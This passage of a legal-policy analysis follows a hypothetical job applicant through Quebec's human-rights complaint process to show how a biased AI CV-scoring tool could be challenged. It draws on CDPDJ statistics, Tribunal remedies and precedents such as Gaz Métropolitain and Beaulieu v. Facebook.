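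In the Tribunal des droits de la personne's *Rapport d'activités 2025* (2026), interim president Christian Brunelle writes that the Commission increasingly leaves complainants to pursue well-founded cases themselves, which it used to do very rarely. He says a September 2024 directive lets the Commission withdraw even when one side has much stronger legal representation than the other. He warns that some people will give up their rights for lack of support or money.

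Mireille could end up in that position against a retailer and a vendor that both have lawyers. She would have the evidence the Commission had gathered, but she would need an expert to explain it, and Éducaloi says an expert's report must be filed at least 60 days before the trial. She might also be unable to question the vendor's engineers before the trial. When a party asked to question someone before the trial in a 2025 case worth $4,000, the Tribunal looked to the rules of civil procedure for guidance, and those rules don't allow such questioning in smaller claims.

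Mireille has no access to the Tribunal if the Committee finds the evidence insufficient. The Quebec Court of Appeal decided this in *Ménard v. Rivet* in 1997, describing the Commission as a filter, and the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in 2015 that access to the Tribunal depends on the Commission's complaint process. She could still sue in the ordinary courts. The Commission's work suspends the time limit for suing, so if she had complained ten months after her rejection, she would have 26 months left of a three-year limit.

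This rule disadvantages complaints about algorithms, because the Committee may find the evidence insufficient either because the tool is fair or because the vendor, which is in Virginia, did not send the model. In both cases, Mireille loses access to the specialised court and the chance of a free lawyer, and she has to start again in the ordinary courts without the records the Commission failed to get.

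The investigation also limits what the Tribunal can decide. In a 2025 case, a homeless man who lived in his car had received almost 230 tickets. The Commission had investigated the tickets and some of his encounters with the police, but not the city's rules and structures, so the Tribunal declined to rule on systemic discrimination. If the investigator looks only at Mireille's score, the Tribunal may likewise be unable to rule on how the tool treats everyone else.

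### What the Tribunal can award

Section 49 entitles a victim of unlawful interference with a Quebec Charter right to have the interference stopped and to be compensated for material and moral harm. If the interference was also intentional, the Tribunal can add punitive damages. Section 80 is broader because, in the English text of the National Assembly of Québec's *The Québec Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms*, it covers redress for the victim and, where consistent with the public interest, "any appropriate measure" against the person at fault.

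The Tribunal's 2025 report groups most of its discrimination judgments under contracts and profiling and has no heading for hiring, so housing offers the nearest guide to the sums. The Tribunal found two refusals to rent discriminatory that year:

| | Mathieu Desjardins | Cynthia Martin-Desgagné |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the refusal | He was 32, and the landlord wanted older tenants | Her assistance dog weighed 50 pounds, and the limit was 20 |
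| Material damages | $1,800 | None |
| Moral damages | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| Punitive damages | $1,000 from the manager | $500 from each of two defendants |
| Total | $5,300 | $7,000 |

A tenant-screening program could easily apply a rule like the 20-pound limit. The manager allowed exceptions for autism, deafness, blindness and physical disabilities, but not for Martin-Desgagné's major depression with anxiety. The Tribunal criticised the manager for refusing to look for a solution. A program that automatically rejects people without letting them ask for an exception would have the same fault.

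In a third housing case, a landlord refused to rent a $1,600-a-month flat to a man whose documents suggested an income of $1,500 a month. The Tribunal dismissed the claim, holding that income alone does not establish a person's social condition. A complaint against a scoring tool that rejects tenants only because their income is too low might fail for the same reason.

Lost pay could make a hiring award much larger, as it did for Latif before he lost on appeal. But Latif had a job offer, while Mireille lost only the chance to have someone read her CV. Suppose the retailer hired 20 of the 376 applicants whose files the recruiter opened. An average applicant in that group had about a 5% chance of a job, so Mireille would struggle to prove that she would probably have been hired. Her claim would mostly be for moral harm, and an award of a few thousand dollars might not cover the expert's fees.

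Punitive damages seem unlikely if the retailer never suspected a problem because, according to Éducaloi, the defendant must have intended the result of its behaviour. The Tribunal can infer intent from what a defendant must have foreseen, as it did with Martin-Desgagné's experienced rental manager. A retailer that kept using the tool after receiving a test report that showed the penalty would be in a similar position. This gives companies a perverse incentive not to test, although without tests they will find it harder to justify their tools.

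Besides awarding money, the Tribunal can respond to one person's case with orders about a general practice. In another 2025 judgment, it found that police in Terrebonne had racially profiled a Black driver, Ted Michel, and awarded him $12,000 in moral damages and $3,000 in punitive damages. It also ordered the city to have an expert train its officers, and to collect and publish anonymised data on the perceived race of the people they stop.

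### What each remedy would do to the tool

| Remedy | What it changes | Does the retailer need the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh decision by a person | The result for the applicant | No |
| A lower cut-off | How many files the recruiter opens | No |
| Retraining | How the model weighs each input | Yes |
| Independent testing | What people know about the tool | Usually, for a test account |
| Withdrawal | Whether the retailer uses the tool | No |

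For a fresh decision, a recruiter would read Mireille's CV without seeing the score. This would take little enough time to offer everyone, since reading the 624 unopened files at five minutes each would take 52 hours. By then the retailer may have filled the jobs, so the order would have to guarantee successful applicants an interview for the next opening. A different recruiter should read the files using written criteria, because the model may have learned its bias from the old recruiters' decisions.

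Lowering the cut-off is just as easy, but it can improve the statistics without removing the bias. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, and that at a cut-off of 65, 40% of majority applicants and 28% of minority applicants pass, as before. If the retailer lowers the cut-off to 58, about 67% and 55% pass. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, just above the American rule of thumb, but the gap grows slightly, to almost 13 points. The recruiter has to read about 647 files instead of 376. Mireille now passes with her 61, but a Haitian diploma still lowers an applicant's score by three points, and someone else now fails because of it.

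The retailer could instead set a lower cut-off for minority applicants only. That would be a distinction based on race, so it would probably need to be part of an equal-access programme, which section 86 deems non-discriminatory if it complies with the Quebec Charter. The retailer would also need to know applicants' race.

Retraining changes the model itself, but an order that only requires retraining could achieve very little. If the vendor deletes the diploma and the postal code but trains on the same past decisions, the new model may apply the same penalty through other proxies. A better fix is to change what the model predicts, for example by replacing past interview decisions with careful ratings of job performance. Collecting those ratings could take a year or more, and they would cover only people the retailer hired.

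As a partial substitute, a retailer that controls its own application portal can remove the postal code from a CV before sending it to the vendor, and replace "diploma from Port-au-Prince" with "college diploma in management". If the tool runs on a language model, the retailer may also be able to rewrite its instructions, but Karvonen and Marks found that telling models not to discriminate did not reliably work.

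Independent testing does not by itself change anyone's score, so the order has to specify what result counts as a failure. It could require that replacing a Haitian diploma with an equivalent Montreal one change the average score by less than half a point. The test needs enough CVs to detect a difference that small. If the difference varies from CV to CV with a standard deviation of four points, the average over 20 CVs has a standard error of about 0.9, too imprecise to detect a half-point penalty. With 500 CVs, the standard error is about 0.18, which is small enough to detect it.

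Withdrawing the tool is the easiest remedy to describe and verify. But it returns the decision to recruiters, and Eid's experiment suggests that they discriminate too. The retailer could also replace the tool with a competitor's product that has similar biases. An order to withdraw a tool should therefore require the retailer to test any replacement for discrimination before adopting it.

### Whether the vendor can be made to pay or change the model

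An order against the retailer does not bind the vendor. The retailer can ask the vendor for a corrected model and threaten to cancel its contract. This may work if the retailer is a large client, but a small one has little leverage if the vendor would have to maintain a separate version just for it.

Mireille therefore has good reason to name the vendor too, relying on sections 16 and 18. Section 49 does not limit claims to employers either. However, Quebec's courts do not appear to have decided whether these sections apply to a company that only supplies the software. The vendor would reply that it rejected no one and that the retailer chose the cut-off.

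That reply is strongest for a vendor that sells a general program and leaves the settings to its clients, and weaker for one that hosts the portal, ranks the applicants and recommends whom to interview. What the vendor knew may matter too. In a 2025 case about the financial exploitation of an elderly woman, the Tribunal held that a more passive defendant could share liability if he knew about the exploitation. A discrimination case is different, but Mireille could make a similar argument if the vendor's own tests had shown the penalty.

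If the Tribunal held both companies liable for the same harm, it could make each responsible for the full compensation, as it did with Desjardins's landlord and her manager. Mireille could then collect the full amount from the retailer in Montreal. The retailer would probably have to go to another court to recover a share from the vendor. In 2025 the Tribunal refused to hear a men's club's counterclaim for legal fees because the claim had not gone through the Commission, and the retailer's claim against the vendor would face the same objection.

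The same rule is a reason to name the vendor early. If Mireille complains only about the retailer and the Commission never investigates the vendor's role, she may be unable to add the vendor once the case reaches the Tribunal. Even if she wins against the vendor, the order might be hard to enforce if the company has no assets in Quebec.

### Checking compliance after an update

Under the complaint procedure, the CDPDJ closes the file once the respondent has carried out the corrective measures. That works for a payment or an apology, but a model that passes its test in March may penalise Haitian diplomas again after an April update without anyone at the retailer knowing.

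A Tribunal order has more force, because disobeying it is contempt of court. According to Éducaloi, the maximum penalty is a year in prison, a fine of $50,000, or both. But someone has to notice the breach first, and the Quebec Charter sets up no supervision of other orders similar to that for equal-access programmes, which section 89 requires the Commission to supervise and lets it demand reports on.

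The Tribunal also has little room to adjust an order later. It held in 2025 that it can revise its decisions only in the narrow circumstances that section 128 allows. An order to set an input's weight to zero could become meaningless if the vendor switched to another kind of model. An order about results, such as a cap on the difference in scores between matched CVs, would last longer.

The Terrebonne order to publish data is a useful precedent, but the retailer could not copy it exactly. Police officers can record the perceived race of a driver they have stopped, whereas a scoring tool receives only a CV. Regular tests with matched CVs would be more practical. If the vendor updates its model every month, testing each update over two years of supervision would take 24 tests, and a computer could run each in minutes.

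Éducaloi notes that a judge can't grant more than the application asks for, so the Commission, or Mireille if she goes alone, would have to request all this at the start. She could ask for a fresh decision on her application, compensation, and two years of tests by an outside expert who reports to the Commission after every update. If the vendor refuses a test account or the tool fails, the order could require the retailer to stop using the tool within 30 days, which the retailer can do without the vendor's help.

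## How many people the route serves, how fast and with what result

Most people who complain to the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse (CDPDJ) get no remedy. According to its annual report, the Commission received 2,938 complaints and reports in the year to 31 March 2025, and the Complaints Committee found the evidence sufficient in 119 cases. These seem to be the latest full-year figures, since the CDPDJ's home page had no news of a 2025–26 report in late October 2026.

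Complaints and reports rose by 25% in one year and 41% in two. Over the last of those years, the staff who receive, evaluate, mediate and investigate them fell from 74 to 68. That works out at 43 new complaints per employee, up from 32 the year before.

### What became of the complaints

The Commission opened 1,292 files during the year and closed 2,968. The number closed is much higher mainly because it seems to include complaints that staff turned away at the start, so the gap doesn't mean that the Commission cleared a huge backlog.

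| Why the Commission closed the file | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The facts did not amount to discrimination, harassment or exploitation under the Quebec Charter | 886 | 30% |
| Administrative reasons | 637 | 21% |
| The matter was outside its jurisdiction | 549 | 18% |
| It stopped acting during the investigation | 330 | 11% |
| The Complaints Committee closed the file or left the case to the complainant | 290 | 10% |
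| The parties settled | 266 | 9% |
| A court gave judgment, or another reason | 10 | under 1% |

The administrative reasons include late complaints and complainants who stopped responding. If Mireille found out about the scoring tool after the time limit, her complaint would probably be counted in this row, and readers could not distinguish it from one made by someone who had lost interest.

The mediation service handled 206 files and settled 163 of them, or 79%. That is a good rate, but it covers only disputes in which both sides had agreed to mediation. The Committee made 367 decisions. It closed 226 files for insufficient evidence and 22 because further searching seemed futile, and the other 119 had sufficient evidence. It met 18 times, so a dispute over matched CVs and standard errors would be one of about 20 files decided at a meeting.

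Mireille can't estimate her chances from these totals. The Committee found the evidence sufficient in 119 files, or 32% of those it decided, but that percentage leaves out everyone who had already settled, given up or been turned away. Dividing 119 by all the complaints received gives 4%, but many of those 119 people must have complained the year before.

The totals also include cases of exploitation of elderly or disabled people, which are handled differently from discrimination. A witness can report exploitation without the victim's consent, and the aim is often to get someone to safety. The Commission opened 38 of that year's 59 exploitation investigations on its own initiative. Excluding exploitation cases, it received 2,407 complaints, opened 948 files and closed 2,437. The Committee's 367 decisions include both kinds of case.

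The federal body, the Canadian Human Rights Commission, is busier too. Carolino (2026) reports in *Canadian Human Rights Commission notes five-year high in accepted discrimination complaints* that the number of discrimination complaints the commission accepted reached a five-year high in 2025. The closest Quebec figure is the 948 files opened, up from 771 two years earlier. The periods differ slightly because the Canadian Human Rights Commission (2026) reports by calendar year.

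### How visible discrimination fares

The annual report doesn't show which kinds of complaint succeed. Figures that the CDPDJ (2026) released in August, in reply to an access-to-information request, give some indication for disability. They cover the files it closed between April 2022 and March 2025, with a separate count of those involving guide or assistance dogs.

| | Dog files | Other disability files |
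|---|---|---|
| Closed | 202 | 1,560 |
| Settled | 67 (33%) | 233 (15%) |
| Closed for insufficient evidence | 17 (8%) | 222 (14%) |
| Evidence sufficient, but case left to the complainant | 24 (12%) | 9 (under 1%) |

About four dog files settled for every one that failed for lack of evidence. In the other disability files, the two outcomes were about equally common. A driver who refuses a dog usually does so to the customer's face, the law is fairly settled, and the company can fix the problem by telling its drivers to take dogs. None of this is true of a CV-scoring tool. The comparison is rough, since "other disability files" covers everything from a missing ramp to a dismissal, but I would not expect complaints about algorithms to do as well as the dog files.

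### From a finding to a judgment

Of the 119 cases with sufficient evidence, the Commission took on 77 and left 42 (about 35%) to the complainants, almost the same share as the year before. These figures include only three months under the directive that the Tribunal's president criticised, which took effect on 1 January 2025, so they may not reflect the increase in withdrawals he complained of.

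The files involving dogs made up 24 of the 33 well-supported disability cases that the Commission did not take to court in those three years. This fits its policy of staying out of disputes that raise nothing new.

The Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse started 37 court actions in 2024–25 and negotiated 58 settlements, 37 of them before going to court. In 22 of the 36 claims it analysed, it asked for public-interest measures or systemic changes as well as any compensation for the victim. It could also ask for these in a claim about Mireille's tool.

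Only eight of the Tribunal's 16 judgments in the Commission's cases decided the merits. At that rate, if one in a hundred such decisions concerned an AI decision system, the Tribunal would decide one AI case about every twelve years. Complainants who go to the Tribunal without the Commission would add a few, and the Commission could pick an AI case because the law is unsettled. Even so, case law on algorithms is likely to build up slowly.

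### How long it takes

The Commission aims to give the parties its decision within 15 months of the complaint, on average. It took 6.9 months for all complaints and reports, down from 8.3 the year before, and 13.5 months for those it investigated, down from 14.1.

Most of the improvement in the overall average comes from a change in the mix of files. The Commission closed 549 files as outside its jurisdiction, compared with 67 a year earlier, and such files presumably take little time. Investigated files fell from 45.5% of the total to 36.8%. The published averages imply that the remaining files took about 3.1 months each, compared with 3.5 the year before. If the mix had stayed the same, the overall average would have been

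0.455 × 13.5 + 0.545 × 3.1 ≈ 7.8 months

Faster work explains only about half a month of the 1.4-month drop. Either way, the relevant figure for Mireille is 13.5 months, because a disputed complaint about a scoring tool will probably need an investigation.

Times vary widely around that figure. The Commission finished 86% of files in under 15 months. If nearly all the slower ones were investigations, almost four investigations in ten took 15 months or more. A case that needs an outside expert and records from a vendor in Virginia could easily take that long.

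The published times include the wait before the Commission assigns a file to someone, according to its reply to another access request (CDPDJ, 2026). But handling the online complaint form is an earlier step that is measured separately, so Mireille may wait somewhat longer than the published averages.

A vendor that updates its model every month would release 13 new versions during an average investigation. The retailer's one-year duty to keep Mireille's information could also expire before the investigation ends.

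The averages do not include time at the Tribunal or any other court stage. In Latif's case, more than six years passed between Bombardier's refusal and the Tribunal's judgment. His case was old and unusually complicated, so it is a poor guide to the typical wait. But a first case about an algorithm would probably be complicated too.

### Grounds, sectors and the missing category

The annual report sorts the 948 discrimination and harassment files by ground and sector.

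| Sector | Disability | Race, colour or origin | Age | Other grounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 142 | 70 | 32 | 128 | 372 |
| Housing | 18 | 8 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Contracts, goods and services | 109 | 65 | 10 | 45 | 229 |
| Transport and public places | 177 | 21 | 1 | 20 | 219 |
| Other | 3 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 73 |
| Total | 449 | 224 | 51 | 224 | 948 |

Work accounts for 39% of the files and housing for only 6%. The other grounds include criminal record (58 files), sex (34), pregnancy (30) and social condition (21). The Quebec Charter prohibits discrimination based on a criminal record only in employment.

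Mireille's complaint would join the 70 files about race, colour or origin at work. Those files cover harassment and dismissal as well as hiring, so fewer than 70 must be from people who said an employer turned them down because of their origin. Judging by Eid's experiment with invented CVs, these files represent only a small part of the problem. A complaint from a tenant whom a screening program rejected for being on social assistance would join the 13 housing files about social condition.

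The tables have no category for decisions made with software, so a complaint about a scoring tool would look the same as one about a prejudiced manager. There appears to be no public record of a Commission or Tribunal case about an AI decision system. There may still have been complaints about one, because mediated settlements are usually confidential. Some of the 372 people with files about work may also have been disadvantaged by a program's decision without knowing it.

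An access request might not answer the question either. Quebec's access law covers only documents that an organisation can provide without calculating or comparing information, so the Commission would not have to search its files and count those that mention an algorithm. It can count assistance-dog files because it already records them separately. Adding a similar label for automated decisions would take little effort, but staff could apply it only when someone knew that software was involved.

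### One vendor's applicants and the Commission's caseload

Suppose a vendor's tool scores 100,000 applicants a year across all its clients, and 20,000 of them are from a minority. If 40% of majority applicants and 28% of minority applicants pass, as in the earlier example, 2,400 more minority applicants would have passed at the majority's rate. The Commission received 2,407 discrimination and harassment complaints in 2024–25, on all grounds and across Quebec. A single biased tool could therefore deprive about as many people of a fair chance in a year as the Commission receives complaints.

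Even a much smaller bias, a gap of one percentage point, would cause 200 minority applicants to lose out, nearly as many as the 224 files the Commission opened about race, colour or origin.

Very few of the people affected would complain, so the Commission is unlikely to be overwhelmed by complaints about algorithms. If one in a hundred of the 2,400 people affected did, it would receive 24 complaints. Investigating even one of them properly would be harder than handling the number. The Commission spent about $7.1 million on receiving, evaluating, mediating and investigating complaints, or roughly $2,400 for each file it closed. An expert charging $200 an hour would use up that amount in 12 hours, perhaps before the vendor had provided the right version of the model.

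The cost of examining the tool looks more reasonable when spread over everyone it scored. The Commission would have to obtain and test the model only once, and the results would be evidence for all 24 complainants, though each would still need her own CV re-scored. A $50,000 examination would cost about $2,100 per complaint, or 50 cents for each of the 100,000 applicants.

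## Harms spread across a group

In the running example, the tool passed 56 of the 200 minority applicants. At the majority's pass rate of 40% it would have passed 80, so 24 people lost the chance to have the recruiter read their CVs. The totals don't show which of the 144 minority applicants who failed are those 24. If we know nothing else about a minority applicant who failed, the chance that she is one of the 24 is one in six.

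The figure depends a little on how the recruiter works. If she always reads exactly 376 files, equal treatment would mean passing 37.6% of each group, including about 75 minority applicants. In that case, 19 minority applicants, about one in eight of those who failed, lost their places to majority applicants.

### Lost wages and lost chances

To recover lost wages, an applicant has to prove that she would probably have got the job. The chance that the recruiter would have opened her file is one in six, and about 5% of the applicants whose files the recruiter opened got a job. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of just under 1% that a particular applicant lost the job because of the tool, which is well short of what she has to prove. If the job would have paid $10,000 more than she earned elsewhere, the average loss is about $90 per applicant. Together, the 144 applicants lost about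 1.3 jobs.

Re-scoring can sometimes indicate whether a particular person lost out, rather than giving only an average for the group. When an expert changes Mireille's diploma and postal code, she passes, so she is very probably one of the people who lost out. With a working copy of the model, the expert could repeat this for all 144. If the vendor has overwritten the model, one in six may be the best estimate available.

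A finding of discrimination does not depend on that estimate, because a prohibited ground only has to be a factor in the decision. The argument is weaker for applicants who scored far below the cut-off, but in Gaz Métropolitain, described below, the Tribunal compensated people for having to go through a biased selection process even though they could not show that they would have got the job.

A minority applicant has a weaker case if her CV contains none of the features the tool penalises, even though those features lower her group's pass rate.

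### A small penalty, many times over

Hardly anyone would complain about an average loss of $90, but people apply for many jobs. If someone applied to 30 employers with similar tools, an average of 12 would open her file at the majority's rate, and between eight and nine at the minority's. The lower rate could mean a longer search and a worse job. Yet each employer could truthfully say that its own tool probably made no difference to her.

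The Quebec Charter plainly covers this kind of harm, but no single applicant has enough at stake to justify paying for the evidence. Applicants can share the cost only if they know about each other.

### The residents of J9X

Other people suffer the same kind of harm without belonging to a group the law lists. In February 2021 the CDPDJ (2021) published an example from its then president, Philippe-André Tessier. A predictive model may estimate that 80% of the people in postal code J9X, in Rouyn-Noranda in north-western Quebec, pay their bills late. Someone who lives there may have trouble getting credit because of that estimate, even if her name appears nowhere in the data.

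The model's prediction may be accurate for J9X as a whole but wrong for her. If 80% of residents pay late, a lender that refuses the whole area also turns down the 20% who pay on time, because of their neighbours. A human loan officer might notice a spotless payment record. A model can also take that record into account, but only if it is among the inputs and has enough weight to offset the postal code.

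Place of residence is not one of the fourteen grounds in section 10, so a resident has to connect the postal code with one of them. Suppose a lender's model takes 20 points off applicants from two districts of the same city. The first district has the same ethnic mix as the rest of the city. In the second, 60% of the residents are Black, compared with 10% in the city as a whole. The deduction has an obvious connection with race only in the second district. Even there, a white resident might struggle to show that race was a factor in the lender's decision to refuse him.

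Social condition is the most promising ground for J9X itself, because late payment often goes with low income or insecure work. The Tribunal's 2025 ruling that income alone does not establish a person's social condition makes this argument harder. The ground may also be unavailable, depending on the lender. *Les droits de la personne et la discrimination systémique au travail*, by the union lawyer Annick Desjardins (2012), compares the federal and Quebec grounds, and the federal list does not include social condition. A resident could therefore try the argument against a credit union but not against a bank.

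Privacy law does not require a prohibited ground, so a resident whom a credit union automatically refused might at least learn that her postal code was a factor. But she could not have it corrected, because it is accurate. The prediction about her postal area, J9X, came from other people's payments, over which she has no rights. Tessier similarly said in 2021 that data can affect a person's rights even if it no longer identifies anyone directly.

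Models can also form groups that have no name, such as people who apply after midnight from an old phone. If such a group has no connection with a prohibited ground, its members may have been treated arbitrarily, but they have no discrimination complaint, however much evidence they have about the tool.

### Disabled people whom the averages hide

Disability is a listed ground, but disabled people differ from one another as much as they differ from everyone else. A tool can therefore fail some of them completely without much effect on the figures for disabled people as a group.

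Suppose the retailer asks applicants to answer questions on video, and the tool transcribes the answers and scores the text. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 are disabled, and five of those have a speech impairment that the transcription program cannot handle. The tool fails all five. It passes 40% of the other disabled applicants, the same rate as for applicants who are not disabled.

| | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
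|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 950 | 380 | 40% |
| Disabled, no speech impairment | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| Disabled, with a speech impairment | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All disabled applicants | 50 | 18 | 36% |

The overall pass rate for disabled applicants is 90% of the rate for others, which is above the American four-fifths rule of thumb, and z is about 0.6. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would see nothing wrong. Looking at the five applicants separately doesn't settle the matter either, because five applicants who each had a 40% chance of passing would all fail about one time in thirteen.

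Training makes such failures likely because it usually minimises average error over all examples. If a tool is right for 90% of the 995 other applicants and only 20% of these five, its overall accuracy is still 89.7%. The vendor could work for months on the five and raise that figure by less than half a percentage point.

The harm is also more likely to repeat. If ten employers decided independently and each passed 40% of applicants, an ordinary applicant would have a 0.6% chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same program, an applicant whose speech it cannot transcribe will be rejected by every one.

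*Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle accessibles et équitables* (2025), a national standard from the federal accessibility agency, Normes d'accessibilité Canada, has clauses on breaking performance figures down by group, statistical discrimination, harms that accumulate, and offering an equivalent alternative to the AI system. Disabled people make up at least 30% of the experts on the agency's technical committees. The standard is voluntary and written for federally regulated organisations, so a bank might adopt it, but Mireille's retailer has no particular reason to. Breaking figures down by group also helps less when a group has five members.

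Here, unusually, an individual complaint may work better than statistics. An applicant with a speech impairment can compare her recording with the transcript the tool scored, and anyone can hear that they don't match, which is direct evidence about her own refusal. The remedy would also cost little, since the retailer could interview her by other means. But that would not help a blind applicant whose screen reader doesn't work with the portal, and he would have to complain separately.

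### Complaints by several people, and by associations

A complaint by many people can succeed in Quebec. In June 2021 the CDPDJ (2021) announced that the Court of Appeal had upheld a Tribunal decision in favour of students who worked at the Aluminerie de Bécancour, an aluminium smelter. The company had paid them less than its regular and casual employees because they were students, which the courts treated as discrimination based on social condition. By the time of the trial, 157 students had complained. The company had to compensate them for lost pay and give each of them $1,000 in moral damages.

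The students had advantages that Mireille doesn't. They worked in the same place and knew what they earned, and the company's payroll showed what each of them had lost. The retailer's rejected applicants have never met, and most do not know that a tool scored them. Still, awards to the whole group would put much more pressure on the retailer than one award of a few thousand dollars. If the Tribunal awarded $1,000 to each of the 144, the retailer would owe $144,000, nearly three times the $50,000 that an examination of the tool might cost.

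The main difficulty is getting 144 people into the case, because an organisation needs a victim's written consent to complain for her. The rules have not always been so strict elsewhere in Canada. In a case against the railway company CN, Action travail des femmes, a women's employment group, complained under federal law. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal noted that the group's president had signed the complaint and that it was a complaint of systemic discrimination, not a series of individual complaints. It alleged a practice that "deprives or tends to deprive a class of individuals of employment opportunities", and nobody had to identify which women would have got jobs.

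A complaint worded like that would suit a scoring tool well. When the same association challenged Gaz Métropolitain under the Quebec Charter in 1996, it complained on behalf of particular women the company had rejected.

### Investigations without a complaint

The Commission can avoid part of the problem by investigating on its own initiative. It could choose a widely used tool, summon the records and test the model without waiting for an applicant to discover the software and complain.

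The Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse does use this power for other purposes. More than half of its exploitation investigations in 2024–25 began on its own initiative, and according to its annual report, it also published the results of systemic investigations about children and young people that year. It is harder to tell how often the Commission starts its own investigations into discrimination. Its existing files leave staff little time to look for more, and a complainant waiting for an answer will usually seem more urgent than a tool nobody has complained about.

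After investigating on its own initiative, the Commission can propose that a tool be changed or withdrawn. To ask the Tribunal for compensation on someone's behalf, it still needs that person's written consent, except in cases of exploitation. Consent is easier to get after an investigation, because the Commission could by then have the retailer's list of applicants and write to those whose scores the tool had lowered.

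### Gaz Métropolitain and the women it did not hire

The best Quebec precedent for a biased selection process concerns hiring at Gaz Métropolitain, the Montreal gas company, and involves no AI. In the 1990s the company employed one woman and between 132 and 143 men as network attendants, who inspect and repair the gas network. In June 1995 the company and its union agreed to reserve ten of the next fourteen posts for women and visible minorities. The company then ran a special recruitment drive until 1997, but women kept failing at one stage or another.

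Action travail des femmes complained to the Commission on 18 December 1996. The Commission proposed corrective measures in August 2002, but the company did not comply. In December 2003, the Commission took the case to the Tribunal on behalf of eight women, one of whom later withdrew. The CDPDJ (2008) counted 52 days of hearings between October 2004 and January 2007, with 38 witnesses, including ten experts. In September 2008, the Tribunal found systemic discrimination in hiring.

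A summary by the Tribunal des droits de la personne (2008) goes through the stages one by one:

| Stage | Main problems | Complainants rejected there |
|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements | Few women held the class 3 driving licence the company required, and the cost of the course put others off | None |
| Preliminary interview | Vague aims, subjective questions, unqualified interviewers; it came first, as an elimination round, only for women | 2 |
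| Written test | Harder than the diploma the job required, with questions from a test known to disadvantage women; only some men were exempt | 2 |
| Practical test | Measured more skill than a beginner needed; women had to use gloves and tools sized for men | 2 |
| Medical examination | The company turned down a woman because of restrictions related to her pregnancy | 1 |

The company also required women, but not men, to have experience in jobs that few women had held. It had no job description, and none of its witnesses could clearly identify the skills the work required. The Tribunal found that managers tended to look for people who resembled the men already working there.

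The Tribunal said that statistics can help prove systemic discrimination but are not essential. It described elements that reinforced one another until they excluded women. This reasoning could help Mireille if the evidence about each part of the retailer's process is weak on its own. The scoring tool may slightly lower some applicants' scores, a requirement for Quebec experience may exclude others, and a recruiter who reads only the top of the list makes both effects worse.

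The written test is the closest parallel to a scoring tool. It included questions from the Bennett test, whose discriminatory effects on women were well documented. Gaz Métropolitain had never checked whether people with higher scores did the job better, a step psychologists call criterion validation. The Tribunal held that the company had used a test it knew or should have known disadvantaged women, without showing a rational link to the work. A retailer that buys a CV-scoring tool and never compares its scores with employees' later performance is open to the same criticism.

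The parallel has limits. Everyone could read the questions on the written test, the interviewers could testify, and researchers had studied the Bennett test for years. A vendor's model may be unique to one client, and researchers may never have studied it. The case also predates *Bombardier*, but the two seem compatible because the evidence in *Gaz Métropolitain* was about the process that had rejected these women.

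### What the Tribunal ordered, and how long it took

The Tribunal gave the company three months to draw up an equal-access programme in consultation with the Commission, and kept the power to check and amend it. The company had to give priority to women with the essential skills at a rate of 40%, rank women and men on separate lists, drop the prior licence requirement and the Bennett questions, and adapt its tests and tools to women's bodies. It also had to put every test through criterion validation, an order that could apply almost word for word to a CV-scoring tool.

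The Tribunal ordered the company to give Marie-Claude Côté, who had passed every test, the next available job and six months' lost pay. The other six were to re-enter a fair selection process at the stage they would have reached without the discrimination, and the company had to hire those who succeeded. None of the six received lost wages, but the Tribunal awarded two of them $10,000 and four of them $5,000 for losing the chance to show their abilities in an unbiased process. With moral and punitive damages, the awards to all seven came to about $220,000. The company also had to pay the experts' fees for their reports and testimony.

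An award for a lost chance suits the one-in-six problem because the applicant need not prove that she would have been hired. It may be hard to apply to 144 people. These six women had sat through interviews and tests, some of them humiliating, whereas a tool rejects a CV in a fraction of a second. A tribunal might think $5,000 far too much for an average loss of $90, and might limit the award to people like Mireille whose re-scored CVs would have passed.

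Gaz Métropolitain appealed. According to Desjardins, the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in July 2011 except for the punitive damages awarded to six of the seven women, reducing the total by $45,000. By then, more than 14 years had passed since the complaint. The Commission's investigation alone had taken over five and a half years, far longer than today's average.

The Court of Appeal also overturned many of the Tribunal judgments it heard in those years. Senécal and Brunelle (2015), in *Le Tribunal des droits de la personne devant la Cour d’appel du Québec*, counted 45 appeals decided on the merits between December 1990 and April 2015. In 30 of them, the Court overturned the Tribunal at least partly, in favour of the party accused of discrimination. A judge had allowed each of these appeals to proceed, so the rate for all Tribunal judgments was much lower. But a first large judgment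 against an AI vendor would almost certainly be appealed, and the Commission would have to budget for that.

### Beaulieu v. Facebook

Lyse Beaulieu's case against Facebook directly concerns software, but it did not go through the Commission. First Reference's *Facebook class action goes ahead* reports that Beaulieu, who was in her sixties and looking for work, never saw job advertisements on Facebook and believed that age filters in the advertising system were the reason. In April 2019 she applied to bring a class action, a lawsuit in which one person represents everyone in a similar position. Cassels' *Targeted Online Advertising Forms Basis for Quebec Class Action* (2023) explains that the claim rests on the Quebec Charter and concerns job and housing advertisements targeted by age, sex or race.

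A class action in Quebec needs a judge's permission to begin. Under article 575 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the members' claims must raise similar questions, the alleged facts must support an arguable case, the makeup of the group must make ordinary joint lawsuits impractical, and the representative must be suitable. In 2021, the Superior Court refused permission for a class action against Facebook. It considered the class too broad and objected that users could not decide whether to opt out because they could not know whether Facebook had excluded them.

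That objection would defeat most class actions about hidden algorithms, because the victims' ignorance is part of the harm. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 22 December 2022. CTV News' *Quebec court approves class-action lawsuit against Facebook* quotes the court's view that the number of users who could be involved "is not a reason to refuse authorization". The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed Facebook's application for leave to appeal on 31 August 2023.

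The class in *Beaulieu c. Meta Platforms inc* (Quebec Superior Court, 2026) now consists of Quebec users who were looking for a job or a home, or were interested in job or housing advertisements, and whom Facebook's advertising services excluded from those advertisements because of race, sex or age. It covers the period from 11 April 2016 to 22 December 2022. Beaulieu is asking for moral damages, punitive damages and an injunction to stop the practice.

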